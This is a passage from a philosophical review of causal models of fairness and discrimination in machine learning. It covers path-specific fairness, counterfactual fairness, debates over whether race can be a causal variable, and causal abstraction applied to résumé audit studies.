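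Whether Berkeley treated women unfairly now depends on how we judge department choice. If the choice is the applicant's own business, only the direct route is unfair, and the university has nothing to correct. But if schools had steered girls away from the subjects with the most places, the indirect route would be unfair too, and the unfair effect of sex would be the whole gap between 30 and 45 per cent. The conclusion changes even though the data, the arrows and the arithmetic stay the same. Young would have had a reason to call the indirect route unfair, because her idea of positional difference includes which abilities a society trains in whom.

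The indirect route also reflects how many places each department has, which no applicant chose. Admission rates depend on that number, and department F accepted only 6 or 7 per cent of applicants, whether men or women. The university and its funders presumably helped decide the number of places. An analyst who marks the whole route as fair approves the distribution of places along with the applicants' preferences, because this graph does not separate the two.

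### Permitting by default or forbidding by default

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced two labels for variables that the protected attribute affects. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in the usual reading of the Berkeley admissions case. A proxy is a variable that closely tracks the attribute and that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name.

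From what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, every route from the attribute to the prediction is a problem unless it contains a resolving variable, while from the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

Suppose an employer's screening software scores applicants by X = 5A + 3P + N, with invented weights. A is 1 for the advantaged group, P is 1 if the applicant's name is typical of that group, and N is everything else. A benevolent employer subtracts 3P and keeps the rest, including the five points that advantaged applicants gain from, say, better schools. A sceptic who has not accepted schooling as a resolving variable also subtracts those five points, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

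The default matters a good deal for structural injustice because much of the disadvantage passes through causal paths that nobody has thought to list. A benevolent analyst allows all of these paths, while a sceptical analyst blocks those that the graph contains.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after the analyst has chosen the resolving variables, no test that uses only the observed data can always determine whether a prediction contains unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data, with unresolved discrimination in only one of them. The analyst therefore has to get the graph from a source other than the data, and for a real society the right graph is uncertain.

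### The nearest fair world

Nabi and Shpitser label whole causal routes, rather than variables, as fair or unfair. In their example, an applicant's sex can fairly affect hiring at a building firm through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children the applicant has. A strength test would be inappropriate for an accountancy job, so the same route would be unfair there.

After labelling the routes, the analyst looks for a "fair world". This is a statistical population as similar as possible to the real one, except that the influence along the unfair routes is zero or within a tolerated range. If p is the real distribution of all the recorded variables, the fair world is the distribution q that meets this condition with the smallest value of

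D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

where z runs over every combination of values. D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when q makes combinations rare that are common in reality.

They used the method to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct route alone multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered the model's accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. In census data on income, they ruled out the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. The ratio for those effects had been 3.16 in an ordinary model, and ruling them out lowered accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent.

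The small loss of accuracy in the Florida case depends on treating prior convictions as fair, which Nabi and Shpitser assume only for illustration. If convictions partly reflect where police patrol, as arrests did in Kusner and colleagues' example, the method removes the direct effect of race but leaves the influence of policing in place.

New cases pose a further difficulty because the unfair world produced the defendant's record. Nabi and Shpitser accept that there is no unique way to specify the record that the "fair version" of that person would have. They therefore set aside the affected parts of the record and average over what those parts might have been, which loses information.

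Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend the method from predictions to decisions. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls merit a visit. Race should not affect that decision directly, but perhaps it may do so through facts that predict abuse. They prove that if the analyst adjusts the model's equations for race and for the permitted mediators, the unfair effects stay at zero whatever decision rule the agency adopts and however the outcomes for families come about. They claim to "break the cycle of injustice" in this sense.

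Nabi and colleagues applied their method to 5,278 of the Florida defendants, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored for risk. They treated a high score as a decision to jail someone before trial, then searched for the best policy under different assumptions about how bad it is to release a person who reoffends. Under most of these assumptions, the fair policy narrowed the gap between Black and white incarceration rates but did not close it. They note that restricting the effect of race through prior convictions would narrow the gap further.

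"Nearest" in this method means statistically nearest. The measure D doesn't account for which institutions would have to change to produce the fair world, or how hard they would be to change. Because the method adjusts the equation for race, the fair world may even have a different racial make-up from the real one. That is acceptable for correcting a decision rule, but it makes the fair world a poor model of a society without racial injustice.

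### Does the direct effect hide a moral judgement?

Lily Hu argues in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) that the split between direct and indirect effects is ambiguous until we decide what race is and what is wrong with discrimination. To illustrate Hu's example of wages with invented figures, suppose that being Black lowers a worker's pay by five dollars an hour, and that four of those dollars are lost because the labour market channels Black workers into worse-paid jobs. One analyst draws a single arrow from race to wages and reports a direct effect of five dollars. Another adds a variable for the worker's position in the labour market and reports a direct effect of one dollar. The two agree about every causal fact, but if discrimination is defined as the direct effect of race, the first finds five times as much of it as the second.

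An analyst who keeps adding mediators can make the direct effect disappear. Social scientists sometimes answer that whatever effect remains after all the proper adjustments must be racial animus, so the method does find something real. Hu tests this answer on experiments in which employers receive identical résumés under names such as Jamal and Greg. A gap in employers' responses to Jamals and Gregs looks like racism, but a gap between Katies and Claires would not, because people already know from outside the experiment that Claires aren't thought of as a mistreated group.

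Defenders of causal graphs can reply that a graph makes the judgement open to debate. Kilbertus and colleagues say that the causal approach encourages analysts to examine their data closely and to present their assumptions for discussion alongside their conclusions. Nabi and colleagues want policymakers, lawyers, ethicists or the public to help choose the forbidden routes. Later work, such as *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), still leaves people to judge each route in its context. Hu grants part of this reply in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), allowing that drawing a causal diagram might help public debate.

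The reply works well for labels, since anyone who looks at the Berkeley graph can ask why department choice counts as fair. It works less well for variables left out of the graph, because a reader of the five-dollar graph sees one arrow and nothing to dispute. Hu also observes that expert witnesses in discrimination cases argue over which variables to include as if this were a matter of good statistical practice, so a judge may never learn that the disagreement is moral.

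People who agree on which influences are unfair may still disagree about how to correct for them. Suppose that the effect of race on school grades is unfair, and that Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. Hu asks which white student an employer should compare him with. If the employer corrects for the gap between Black and white students at Jamal's own school, the white student has a 3.9. If the employer corrects for the national gap, the white student has a 3.82 and perhaps attends the mostly white school nearby. Both gaps are real, and the causal facts do not determine which one the employer should use.

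Hu concludes that people first judge which outcomes are wrong and then draw graphs to match, and wonders what extra work the causal reasoning does. At Berkeley, at least, it did some. It could not settle whether anyone had wronged the women, but it did show that telling committees to stop favouring men would have achieved almost nothing. (Hu has a deeper objection as well, which is that race may not act through separable mechanisms at all, as modularity requires.)

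### Driving licences and lotteries

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) argues that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair. In the paper's example, a transport department predicts people's accident rates from their driving ability before it issues licences. Severe visual impairment, which is a disability and therefore a protected attribute, makes people worse drivers. A person with this impairment would have received a different prediction without it, so the department violates counterfactual fairness, even though few people would call the department unfair.

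One could deal with this by making driving ability a resolving variable, but Beigang prefers a rule that doesn't use such labels. "Causal relevance fairness" requires that the attribute's effect on the prediction be no greater than its effect on the outcome. Visual impairment causes accidents, so it may influence the prediction to the same degree.

The licence example is convincing, but the rule has a serious weakness where injustice is structural. It permits more unequal treatment the more the injustice damages people's real prospects. Beigang holds that ethnicity does not cause crime, because ethnic disparities vanish when researchers control for socio-economic factors. That would show only that ethnicity has no direct effect. If racial injustice makes people poor, and poverty makes them more likely to offend, then ethnicity affects crime indirectly, and Beigang's definition counts indirect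 effects. A court could then let ethnicity influence its predictions to the same extent. Likewise, Sandy's landlord could rate single mothers lower for missed payments caused by long commutes and childcare costs.

Another objection concerns what happens when institutions follow causal criteria. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect scores partly through academic preparation and partly by other means, such as test coaching. The college considers the influence through preparation fair and the rest unfair. It has limited places and wants students who will graduate and, to some degree, a diverse class.

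In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied this path-specific criterion was for the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of score. The same was true of full counterfactual fairness.

Suppose an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of admission, and nobody has a higher chance. The criterion requires this to equal the average chance of everyone the applicant might have been in the other group. Since nobody's chance is above 80 per cent, the average can be 80 per cent only if all of those possible counterparts have an 80 per cent chance too. If an applicant with any score might have had any other score in the other group, it follows that every applicant must have an 80 per cent chance.

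The lottery result depends on that last condition. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that it fails if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, as in the equation X = 60 + 10A + U. A university could then satisfy the criterion without a lottery by admitting disadvantaged applicants who score at least 65 and others who score at least 75. But Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. In Silva's variation, where a person's two potential scores are only loosely correlated, a policy that uses only group and score becomes a lottery again. The lottery result also assumes that the criterion compares applicants who match on everything recorded, which Nabi and Shpitser's version does not require.

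A second theorem covers more cases. It shows that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker in a certain family would prefer. These decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, but differ in how much they value diversity. The theorem assumes smoothly spread distributions, and the set-up leaves out any effect that one student's admission has on another's chance of graduating. In the simulation, the preferred alternatives led to more graduates and more admissions from the disadvantaged group.

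A defender of causal criteria could answer that the theorem considers only the preferences of decision-makers, and that an applicant may have a fair complaint about a policy that every admissions officer likes. Chances of graduating may also reflect injustice, for example if poorer students have to work at night. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as settling what is just, but they defend a causal criterion less well when the alternative policy admits more of the people the criterion was supposed to protect. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have institutions choose policies by their expected consequences and include the value of diversity in the objective. Institutions would still need causal reasoning, but they would use it to predict the effects of their decisions.

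### Removing the injustice and leaving race alone

All of these criteria compare the real world with one in which a person's race, sex or disability is different, at least along some causal routes. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) instead compares the real world with one in which race is unchanged but the injustice is removed.

They begin with two ways of deploying police. One system forecasts crime from historical records and sends patrols to districts where it predicts trouble. The other uses cameras spread evenly over the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage and directs officers to the place. Segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority districts, so both systems send more officers there. Residents who have done nothing wrong then face more stops and more danger from the police. Counterfactual fairness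 condemns both systems, because a district with a different racial make-up would probably have had less disinvestment, less crime and fewer patrols. Yet the forecasts seem less fair than the cameras. Loi and colleagues propose a test to explain why:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the conclusion.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, consider a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still support the conclusion there.
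4. If it would, the evidence passes the test. Otherwise it fails.

The mechanism behind the forecasts starts with redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages in districts that lenders had marked as risky, many of them Black. It continues through segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools and scarce jobs to concentrated poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, old crime records would probably be a poor guide to where the next crime will happen, so forecasts based on them fail the test. Camera footage passes because it depends on optics and would show where a robbery happened in a just society too. Some forecasts also pass, since crowds attract pickpockets to busy stations in any society, and a run of burglaries on one street is a reason to expect another there soon.

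When evidence fails the test, the consequences depend on how an institution uses it. Loi and colleagues advise more caution about punitive uses but treat the failure as an extra reason for supportive ones. For example, a city could use the same crime records to decide where to improve street lighting. In medicine, unstable housing may predict that a drug will not help, because patients miss appointments or cannot store it. That evidence fails the test, and the clinic should help with transport or housing instead of withholding the drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, the evidence passes, even when poor access to food and care helped to cause the diabetes.

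This test comes closer to Young's theory than the path-specific methods do, because the analyst has to name an unjust process such as redlining rather than just include a variable for race. But the test applies only to evidence. It does not help a diabetic patient whom injustice made ill, and innocent residents of minority districts are still at greater risk in the city with cameras.

Loi and colleagues answer two objections. One is that unjust structures affect everything, so nobody can coherently imagine removing them while other things stay the same. They reply that many mechanisms, such as optics or the way a body processes a drug, work independently of any injustice. This reply is correct, but it helps most with evidence that passes at the second step. To judge crime records at the third step, an analyst has to imagine how a city would work without segregation, and knowing how optics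 works doesn't help with that.

The other objection is that claims about a just world are speculation. Their reply is that, although nobody can observe such a world, every counterfactual involves uncertainty and reasonable confidence is enough. Two such judgements seem right. In a just society, eyewitnesses would almost certainly still see and report fleeing suspects, and a ZIP code would probably stop predicting whether someone repays a loan, because it does so now by reflecting racial differences in access to wealth.

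The cases in between are harder. Suppose the east of a city has 60 burglaries a year and the west has 20. Concentrated poverty accounts for 30 of the burglaries in the east, and a railway station for another 10. Without the poverty, the east would still have 30 burglaries to the west's 20, so past crime would still be evidence, but weaker. The test is whether the evidence would remain probative, so this case seems to pass. But Loi and colleagues hold that ordinary crime records fail the test on the ground that the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and that reasoning suggests this case should fail too.

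### How many worlds lack the injustice?

*Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* (2022) also distinguishes what race causes from what racism causes, and argues that different views of the counterfactual lead to systematically different numbers. One case is assimilation, where racism pushes people closer to whiteness. An applicant might take an English-sounding name and move to a white suburb to avoid discrimination. Changing this applicant's race in a model may alter little, because the record already looks like a white applicant's, but removing racism could alter a great deal, including the name and address, which the applicant never wanted. The paper draws on disability studies, where a similar choice arises. For a wheelchair user at the bottom of some steps, the counterfactual could be that the person can walk or that the building has a ramp.

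An analyst who removes an unjust influence still has to decide what replaces it. In the equation X = 60 + 10A + U, the analyst might delete the term 10A, so that everyone scores 60 + U. The disadvantaged applicant who scored 65 still scores 65, and every advantaged applicant loses ten points. But the same equation can be written as X = 70 − 10(1 − A) + U. Deleting the middle term now gives everyone 70 + U, and the applicant scores 75. The ten points might be a privilege, such as private tutoring, or a penalty, such as badly funded schools, and the equation is the same either way. Both deletions rank applicants by U, but with a pass mark of 70 the applicant fails under the first and passes under the second.

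The Berkeley figures raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the injustice was the steering of women away from departments with high admission rates, and that without it women would have applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men. If each department had kept its admission rate for women, 51 per cent of them would have got in. That is nearly 390 more women than in reality, and the university would have needed places for them. If the number of places had instead stayed the same and departments had treated the sexes alike, 39 per cent of both sexes would have got in, and about 155 places would have gone to women instead of men. Both calculations leave men's applications unchanged, but men might also have applied differently in a just society.

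Loi and colleagues ask for a nearby world, but that requirement doesn't determine which of these two to use. Which is nearer depends on whether it is easier to fund new places or to redistribute the existing ones, and the Berkeley graph has no variable for either. The ambiguity is often harmless for their own test, because footage would locate a robbery in every plausible version of a just city. It matters more to anyone who needs a number, such as a university asking what share of its female applicants it would have admitted without the injustice. The answer could be 39 per cent or 51 per cent.

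## Whether race and gender can be variables in a causal model

Counterfactual fairness and the path-specific methods require an analyst to change a person's race or sex in a model while leaving the other equations as they are. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that this makes no sense, because race and sex partly consist of the things they are supposed to cause. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection in four steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

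1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if that person's race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that an analyst can change race without the same act also changing the model's other variables.
3. Race is a social construction. Some of its supposed effects are part of what race is, so nobody can change race separately from them.
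4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

A parallel argument applies to gender, religion and disability. The argument's conclusion is about discrimination, but it matters for structural injustice too, because the definition of counterfactual fairness requires a variable A for the group. Young's account of groups also supports the third step. She defines a group by its members' social positions, so an arrow from group membership to opportunities treats as an effect something she counts as part of membership. The objection doesn't apply to the small model of Sandy's search for a flat, which has no variable for a group, but without one the model can't show that deposits burden single mothers more than other renters.

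### Race as a treatment

The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued against treating race as a separate cause before anyone had applied that argument to machine learning in detail. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him 50,000 dollars without collateral, a credit record or identification. The sketch is set up like an experiment in which the same man appears as two races. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that courts and social scientists understand discrimination in much this way, treating race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical people in a clinical trial and attributing any difference in outcome to race alone.

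Statisticians raise two further objections to this picture. The first is that a treatment has to be something an experimenter could give or withhold, and nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a traffic stop. The second is that race is present from birth, so nearly everything else about a person, including education, dress and income, comes after it. An analyst cannot isolate race without adjusting for these things, but adjusting for them removes part of the effect of race.

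Kohler-Hausmann regards the difficulty as more than practical. Suppose someone asks how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country. An analyst can compare the two countries' institutions, resources and histories. But if the analyst holds history, language and institutions constant to isolate the effect of Germanness, nothing is left to measure. Kohler-Hausmann considers race similar because slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schooling created the racial categories and gave skin colour its significance. On this view, two job applicants of different races with the same credentials differ in more than race, because race affects what the credentials mean to an employer.

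Kohler-Hausmann proposes replacing the clinical-trial picture with the idea that discrimination is a "thick" concept, a term the philosopher Bernard Williams used for words such as "coward" and "brutality" that describe and judge at once. In this view, an act or practice is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of how the category works in a particular society and a moral view of what people in that category are owed, and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately provides neither.

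The US Department of Justice accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latino drivers. One of its experts analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms, adjusting for everything the forms recorded. The judge found the analysis unsatisfactory, partly because it did not adjust for factors such as how drivers had behaved towards the police. But an officer's impression of a driver's behaviour may depend on the driver's ethnicity. The court treated whether to adjust for behaviour as a question of statistical technique, while Kohler-Hausmann sees it as a question about what an officer may fairly hold against a driver.

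Kohler-Hausmann's definition can include practices that reproduce a category without anyone's hostility, so it is closer to Young's view than the clinical-trial picture is. But it is a weaker argument against causal reasoning than it may seem. If race changes the meaning of a credential, an experimenter who varies race also varies what the credential means. Still, an employer who calls Greg but would not have called Jamal has responded to a difference between them, and that is a causal fact whatever we call the difference.

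### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to the causal graphs that computer scientists use. They distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation has no such order in time. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded together, are a water molecule rather than its cause. An experimenter who removes a hydrogen atom is no longer studying water and should not expect what remains to behave like water.

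Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in the pope's infallibility. Modularity then allows the analyst to replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue for every Catholic, leave the other arrows alone, and conclude that Catholicism would otherwise have the same effects. This is absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or doubt the pope, but they object to treating the practices of the whole religion as separate from it.

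They make the same point about sex and academic subjects. The Berkeley graph treats choice of department as an effect of sex, but they hold that the association of mathematics with men is part of what being male or female now means socially. If an analyst equalises men's and women's applications in the model but leaves the direct arrow from sex to admission unchanged, the analyst is assuming that "female" would mean the same to a committee if as many women as men applied to study mathematics.

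They use another example to explain why they think this matters morally. An admissions officer rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers expected less of them, the same rejection would be a different kind of wrong. On this view, the direct effect of sex is wrong in this particular way only because of the wider patterns that causal graphs show as indirect effects. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) applies this to hiring experiments, arguing that anyone who treats race as a mere surface trait can object to employers' preferences only as irrational.

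Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. These diagrams would help answer a different counterfactual question, about how the social meaning of a group would change if those constituents changed. That question is much closer to the one Young asks in her theory. However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not work out such a diagram for sex or give any rules for calculating with one.

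Their distinction between the individual and the social level also limits the objection. If an experimenter changes the name on one application, the social meaning of the name stays the same, so modularity is a reasonable assumption. The assumption is much less reasonable if the model equalises the applications of all men and all women. The objection is therefore weak against small experiments but considerably stronger against models of large social changes, which are the models needed to study structural injustice.

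### What would make the counterfactual true?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what could make a sentence like this true: "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." According to a theory that the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, the sentence is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she isn't Latina.

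But similarity is vague. In one such world, Nora submits the same application except for her answer to the question about ethnicity. In another, she grows up in a white family, probably in another neighbourhood and at another school, and submits a different application. If the university looks only at grades, the sentence is false in the first world and may well be true in the second.

The difficulty affects counterfactuals in general. One example is "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." A world in which Nixon presses the button and the wiring fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins is, so a naive measure of similarity makes the sentence false even if the button worked. Lewis later gave rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature and matching as much of history as possible. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt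 that these rules transfer easily to social categories, and no law of nature determines which version of Nora to consider.

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that a causal model only appears to avoid the problem. Its equations determine what follows when A changes, but in their view whoever wrote the equations had already made the choice. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these models, suggests that people agree about similarity because they share a mental picture of how the world works. That may be true of rocks and windows, but people in different social positions often disagree about how society works.

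Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that counterfactual fairness needs a discredited theory of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is no race to vary. Constructivists hold that history and power made racial categories, and that a person's race can't be separated from everything else about them. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, this leaves only the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject.

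This argument is too quick, because Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the method as changing race while everything else about the individual stays the same. That is true of a test that merely swaps the entry for race in a record, but counterfactual fairness lets everything that depends on race in the model change too, as the applicant's test score did. Kasirzadeh and Smart also raise a better question when they ask how anyone knows which features of a person do not depend on race. They end with ten things that designers should make explicit, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a random variable. Making these explicit would expose a model's assumptions to criticism, although it wouldn't show which assumptions are right.

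### The résumé audit and the first replies

Any theory of race as a cause has to make sense of a famous experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers made-up résumés with randomly assigned names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. Mossé and colleagues report that white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped an applicant more if the name sounded white. The experiment, a type of audit study, seems to show clearly that race caused worse treatment, although the experimenters varied names rather than anyone's race.

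This experiment suggests the reply that Kusner and colleagues give. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that race has too many possible interventions rather than none. An experimenter could change a person's appearance or how other people see that person. One could also imagine changing whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities. These interventions would have different effects, so the shorthand is safe only if the analyst says which one it stands for.

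In Kusner and colleagues' law school model, the arrow from race to LSAT scores must stand for changes to schools, family incomes and neighbourhoods over many years. It cannot stand for a change in an examiner's perception, because the LSAT score comes from multiple-choice answers. Treating race as an abbreviation for these social conditions gives the variable A a meaning, but A then contains most of the social structure that we wanted the model to represent.

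James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose a narrower approach, studying the perception of race. The experimental subject is the decision-maker, and the treatment is that person's perception of an applicant's race. An experimenter can change that perception and treat everything that happened before it as background. Kohler-Hausmann observes that this approach excludes by design all the ways in which race has already shaped the applicants. Weinberger adds that perception cannot replace race in a larger model. If earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications, the current employer's perception of the applicant did not cause that.

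### What do people perceive when they perceive race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply to the idea of perceived race. They imagine Ursula, an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. Ursula shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one, and records whether they scream. Ursula might describe the experiment as changing only the belief about whether the woman is a witch, while the lips and the stick stay the same. But the hat also changes what people take the lip movements and the stick to be. They see a witch casting a spell with a wand when the hat is pointed, and a woman talking to herself and moving a branch when it is flat.

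They argue that race works the same way, citing psychological experiments. In one, participants were more likely to regard a push as violent if a Black person did it. In another, participants were more likely to classify a person in high-status clothing as white. Perceived race therefore both influences other perceptions and is influenced by them.

This affects how researchers should interpret studies that find no difference. Johann Gaebler and colleagues compared Black and white people arrested on the same charges and with the same number of earlier arrests. Prosecutors charged the two groups at similar rates, so the researchers concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging decisions there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that equal records need not mean the same thing to a prosecutor. Black Americans face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, so having no earlier arrests is more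 unexpected for a Black arrestee than for a white one. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take this into account would not regard equal charging as equal treatment. The place of arrest can also mean different things. If police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, a prosecutor may find only the white person's presence there unusual.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also find researchers trying to measure both the whole effect of perceiving someone's race and unlawful discrimination, two aims that can conflict. Other studies have shown that Black-sounding names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, adjusting for class removes part of the effect under study. There may be a good moral reason to adjust for class, but researchers usually present the adjustment as a way to avoid statistical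 bias.

They are persuasive about how to interpret the experiments, but their argument doesn't invalidate the experiments themselves, and isn't meant to. Employers' responses to two whole résumés differ by a measurable amount, even if the name changes how they read every line. A more serious limit for structural injustice is that the perception approach requires someone to perceive the victim's group and react to it. Sandy's landlord can ask for three months' rent without noticing that she is a single mother.

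### Bundles and signals

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest treating race as a "bundle of sticks". The sticks include skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, and an experimenter can change one of them without changing the whole bundle. Like constructivism, this approach treats race as composite. It also lets researchers study features, such as neighbourhood, that do not depend on a single employer's perception.

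Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of race may not keep their effects when they are combined differently. A related proposal in epidemiology interprets the effect of race on health as the gap between Black and white people that would remain if the two groups had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth. Researchers estimate that gap from the present population, in which wealth and race are closely linked. If the wealth gap disappeared, being Black would probably affect health differently, and the estimate would no longer apply.

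Mossé and colleagues think that a formal model can allow for this. A computer's virtual memory is an abstraction of its physical memory, and how the two correspond depends on how the physical memory is being used. Similarly, whether the name Jamal marks someone as Black depends on how many Black and white people have it. If an experiment sent a city's employers a huge number of résumés from Jamals, their associations might change, but an ordinary audit is too small for that. This answers the objection for the audit but not for the epidemiologists' proposal, because equalising two populations' wealth is not a small change.

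Weinberger starts by observing that researchers run these experiments to study racial discrimination, not discrimination against names. Employers treat a name as a signal of race, and the experimenter manipulates the signal. An ideal intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, so once an experimenter has assigned names at random, they no longer carry any information about anybody's race. The experiment works because employers don't know this and respond as if the names did. It therefore reveals how race affects employers' responses along one route, from applicant to name to employer, without anyone having to change a person's race.

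To put race and names in the same model, Weinberger has to deny that names are part of race, which sounds plausible. But Mossé and colleagues point out that he must then say the same of universities, social class, relations of subordination and everything else constructivists consider part of race. If all of these are only signals of race, then race is just appearance and ancestry, and Weinberger has answered the objection by rejecting the constructivist theory of race behind it.

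That is a real drawback but not a decisive one, since some constructivists hold that society gives racial categories their effects while only appearance and ancestry determine who belongs to them. Weinberger's restriction of the analysis to cases in which people or institutions detect someone's race matters more for whether formal methods can represent structural injustice. Weinberger sets aside redlining, which works through indirect proxies, and notes that broader patterns of discrimination do not simply reduce to what particular agents or institutions do, and those patterns are much of what Young wanted to explain.

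### Causal abstraction, with a bird

Mossé and colleagues trace the dispute to an assumption both sides share, that every relevant variable must go into a single causal model. They drop this assumption and describe the same situation with two models at different levels of detail, an approach called causal abstraction. They explain it with the example of a bird trained to peck at red things.

The low-level model has a variable for the exact shade of an object (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether the bird pecks. The high-level model has a variable for the broad colour (red or blue) and the same variable for pecking. An alignment is a function from low-level values to high-level values. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

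Anybody can write down an alignment between any two models, so there has to be a test of whether it is a good one. The test, called causal consistency, compares two routes to an answer. Suppose we paint a crimson object cyan:

- **Intervene, then translate.** Set the shade to cyan in the low-level model. The bird does not peck, and "does not peck" translates as itself.
- **Translate, then intervene.** Cyan translates as blue. Set the colour to blue in the high-level model. The bird does not peck.

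The results agree. If they agree for every intervention, the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one, and it is correct to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. If the bird pecked at crimson and ignored scarlet, the alignment would fail, because the high-level model makes the same prediction for every shade of red. In practice, a looser standard may be enough. If the bird pecks at 96 per cent of crimson objects and 94 per cent of scarlet ones, "red" with an average of 95 per cent is a good summary. If the figures are 90 and 10 per cent, the average of 50 is far from the rate for either shade.

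Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single model in which colour causes shade would violate modularity. Using two models avoids this problem because modularity only has to hold among the variables within each model, and in both of them an experimenter can change the colour without directly changing the pecking. The alignment represents the fact that colour and shade change together.

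For race, the low-level model contains a person's detailed attributes and relations, and the alignment comes from a theory of what race is. The philosopher Paul Taylor's theory includes appearance, ancestry and a social position involving employment, insurance and housing. Charles Mills lists seven criteria, including culture, experience and how people identify themselves. Mossé and colleagues argue that such theories don't imply that a person could change race by moving house, because a feature can be part of what makes up race without being enough to change it.

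Another worry is that getting a job may be part of a person's social position, in which case callbacks would be part of race rather than an effect of it. They answer that a decision an employer has not yet made cannot be part of an applicant's race today, although it may help shape the applicant's position later. This distinction in time lets a model partly represent Young's idea that positions reproduce themselves.

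The résumé audit needs a second alignment, which ignores everything about a person that does not appear on the résumé. Many different people could have the same résumé. Most of the people who could have Greg's are white, and most of those who could have Jamal's are Black. If both alignments pass the consistency test, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

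where "do" marks an intervention. If employers call back 15 per cent of Gregs and 10 per cent of Jamals, to invent some rates, the effect of race is 5 percentage points. The experimenters found it by changing a name, and the model explains why that counts as a finding about race.

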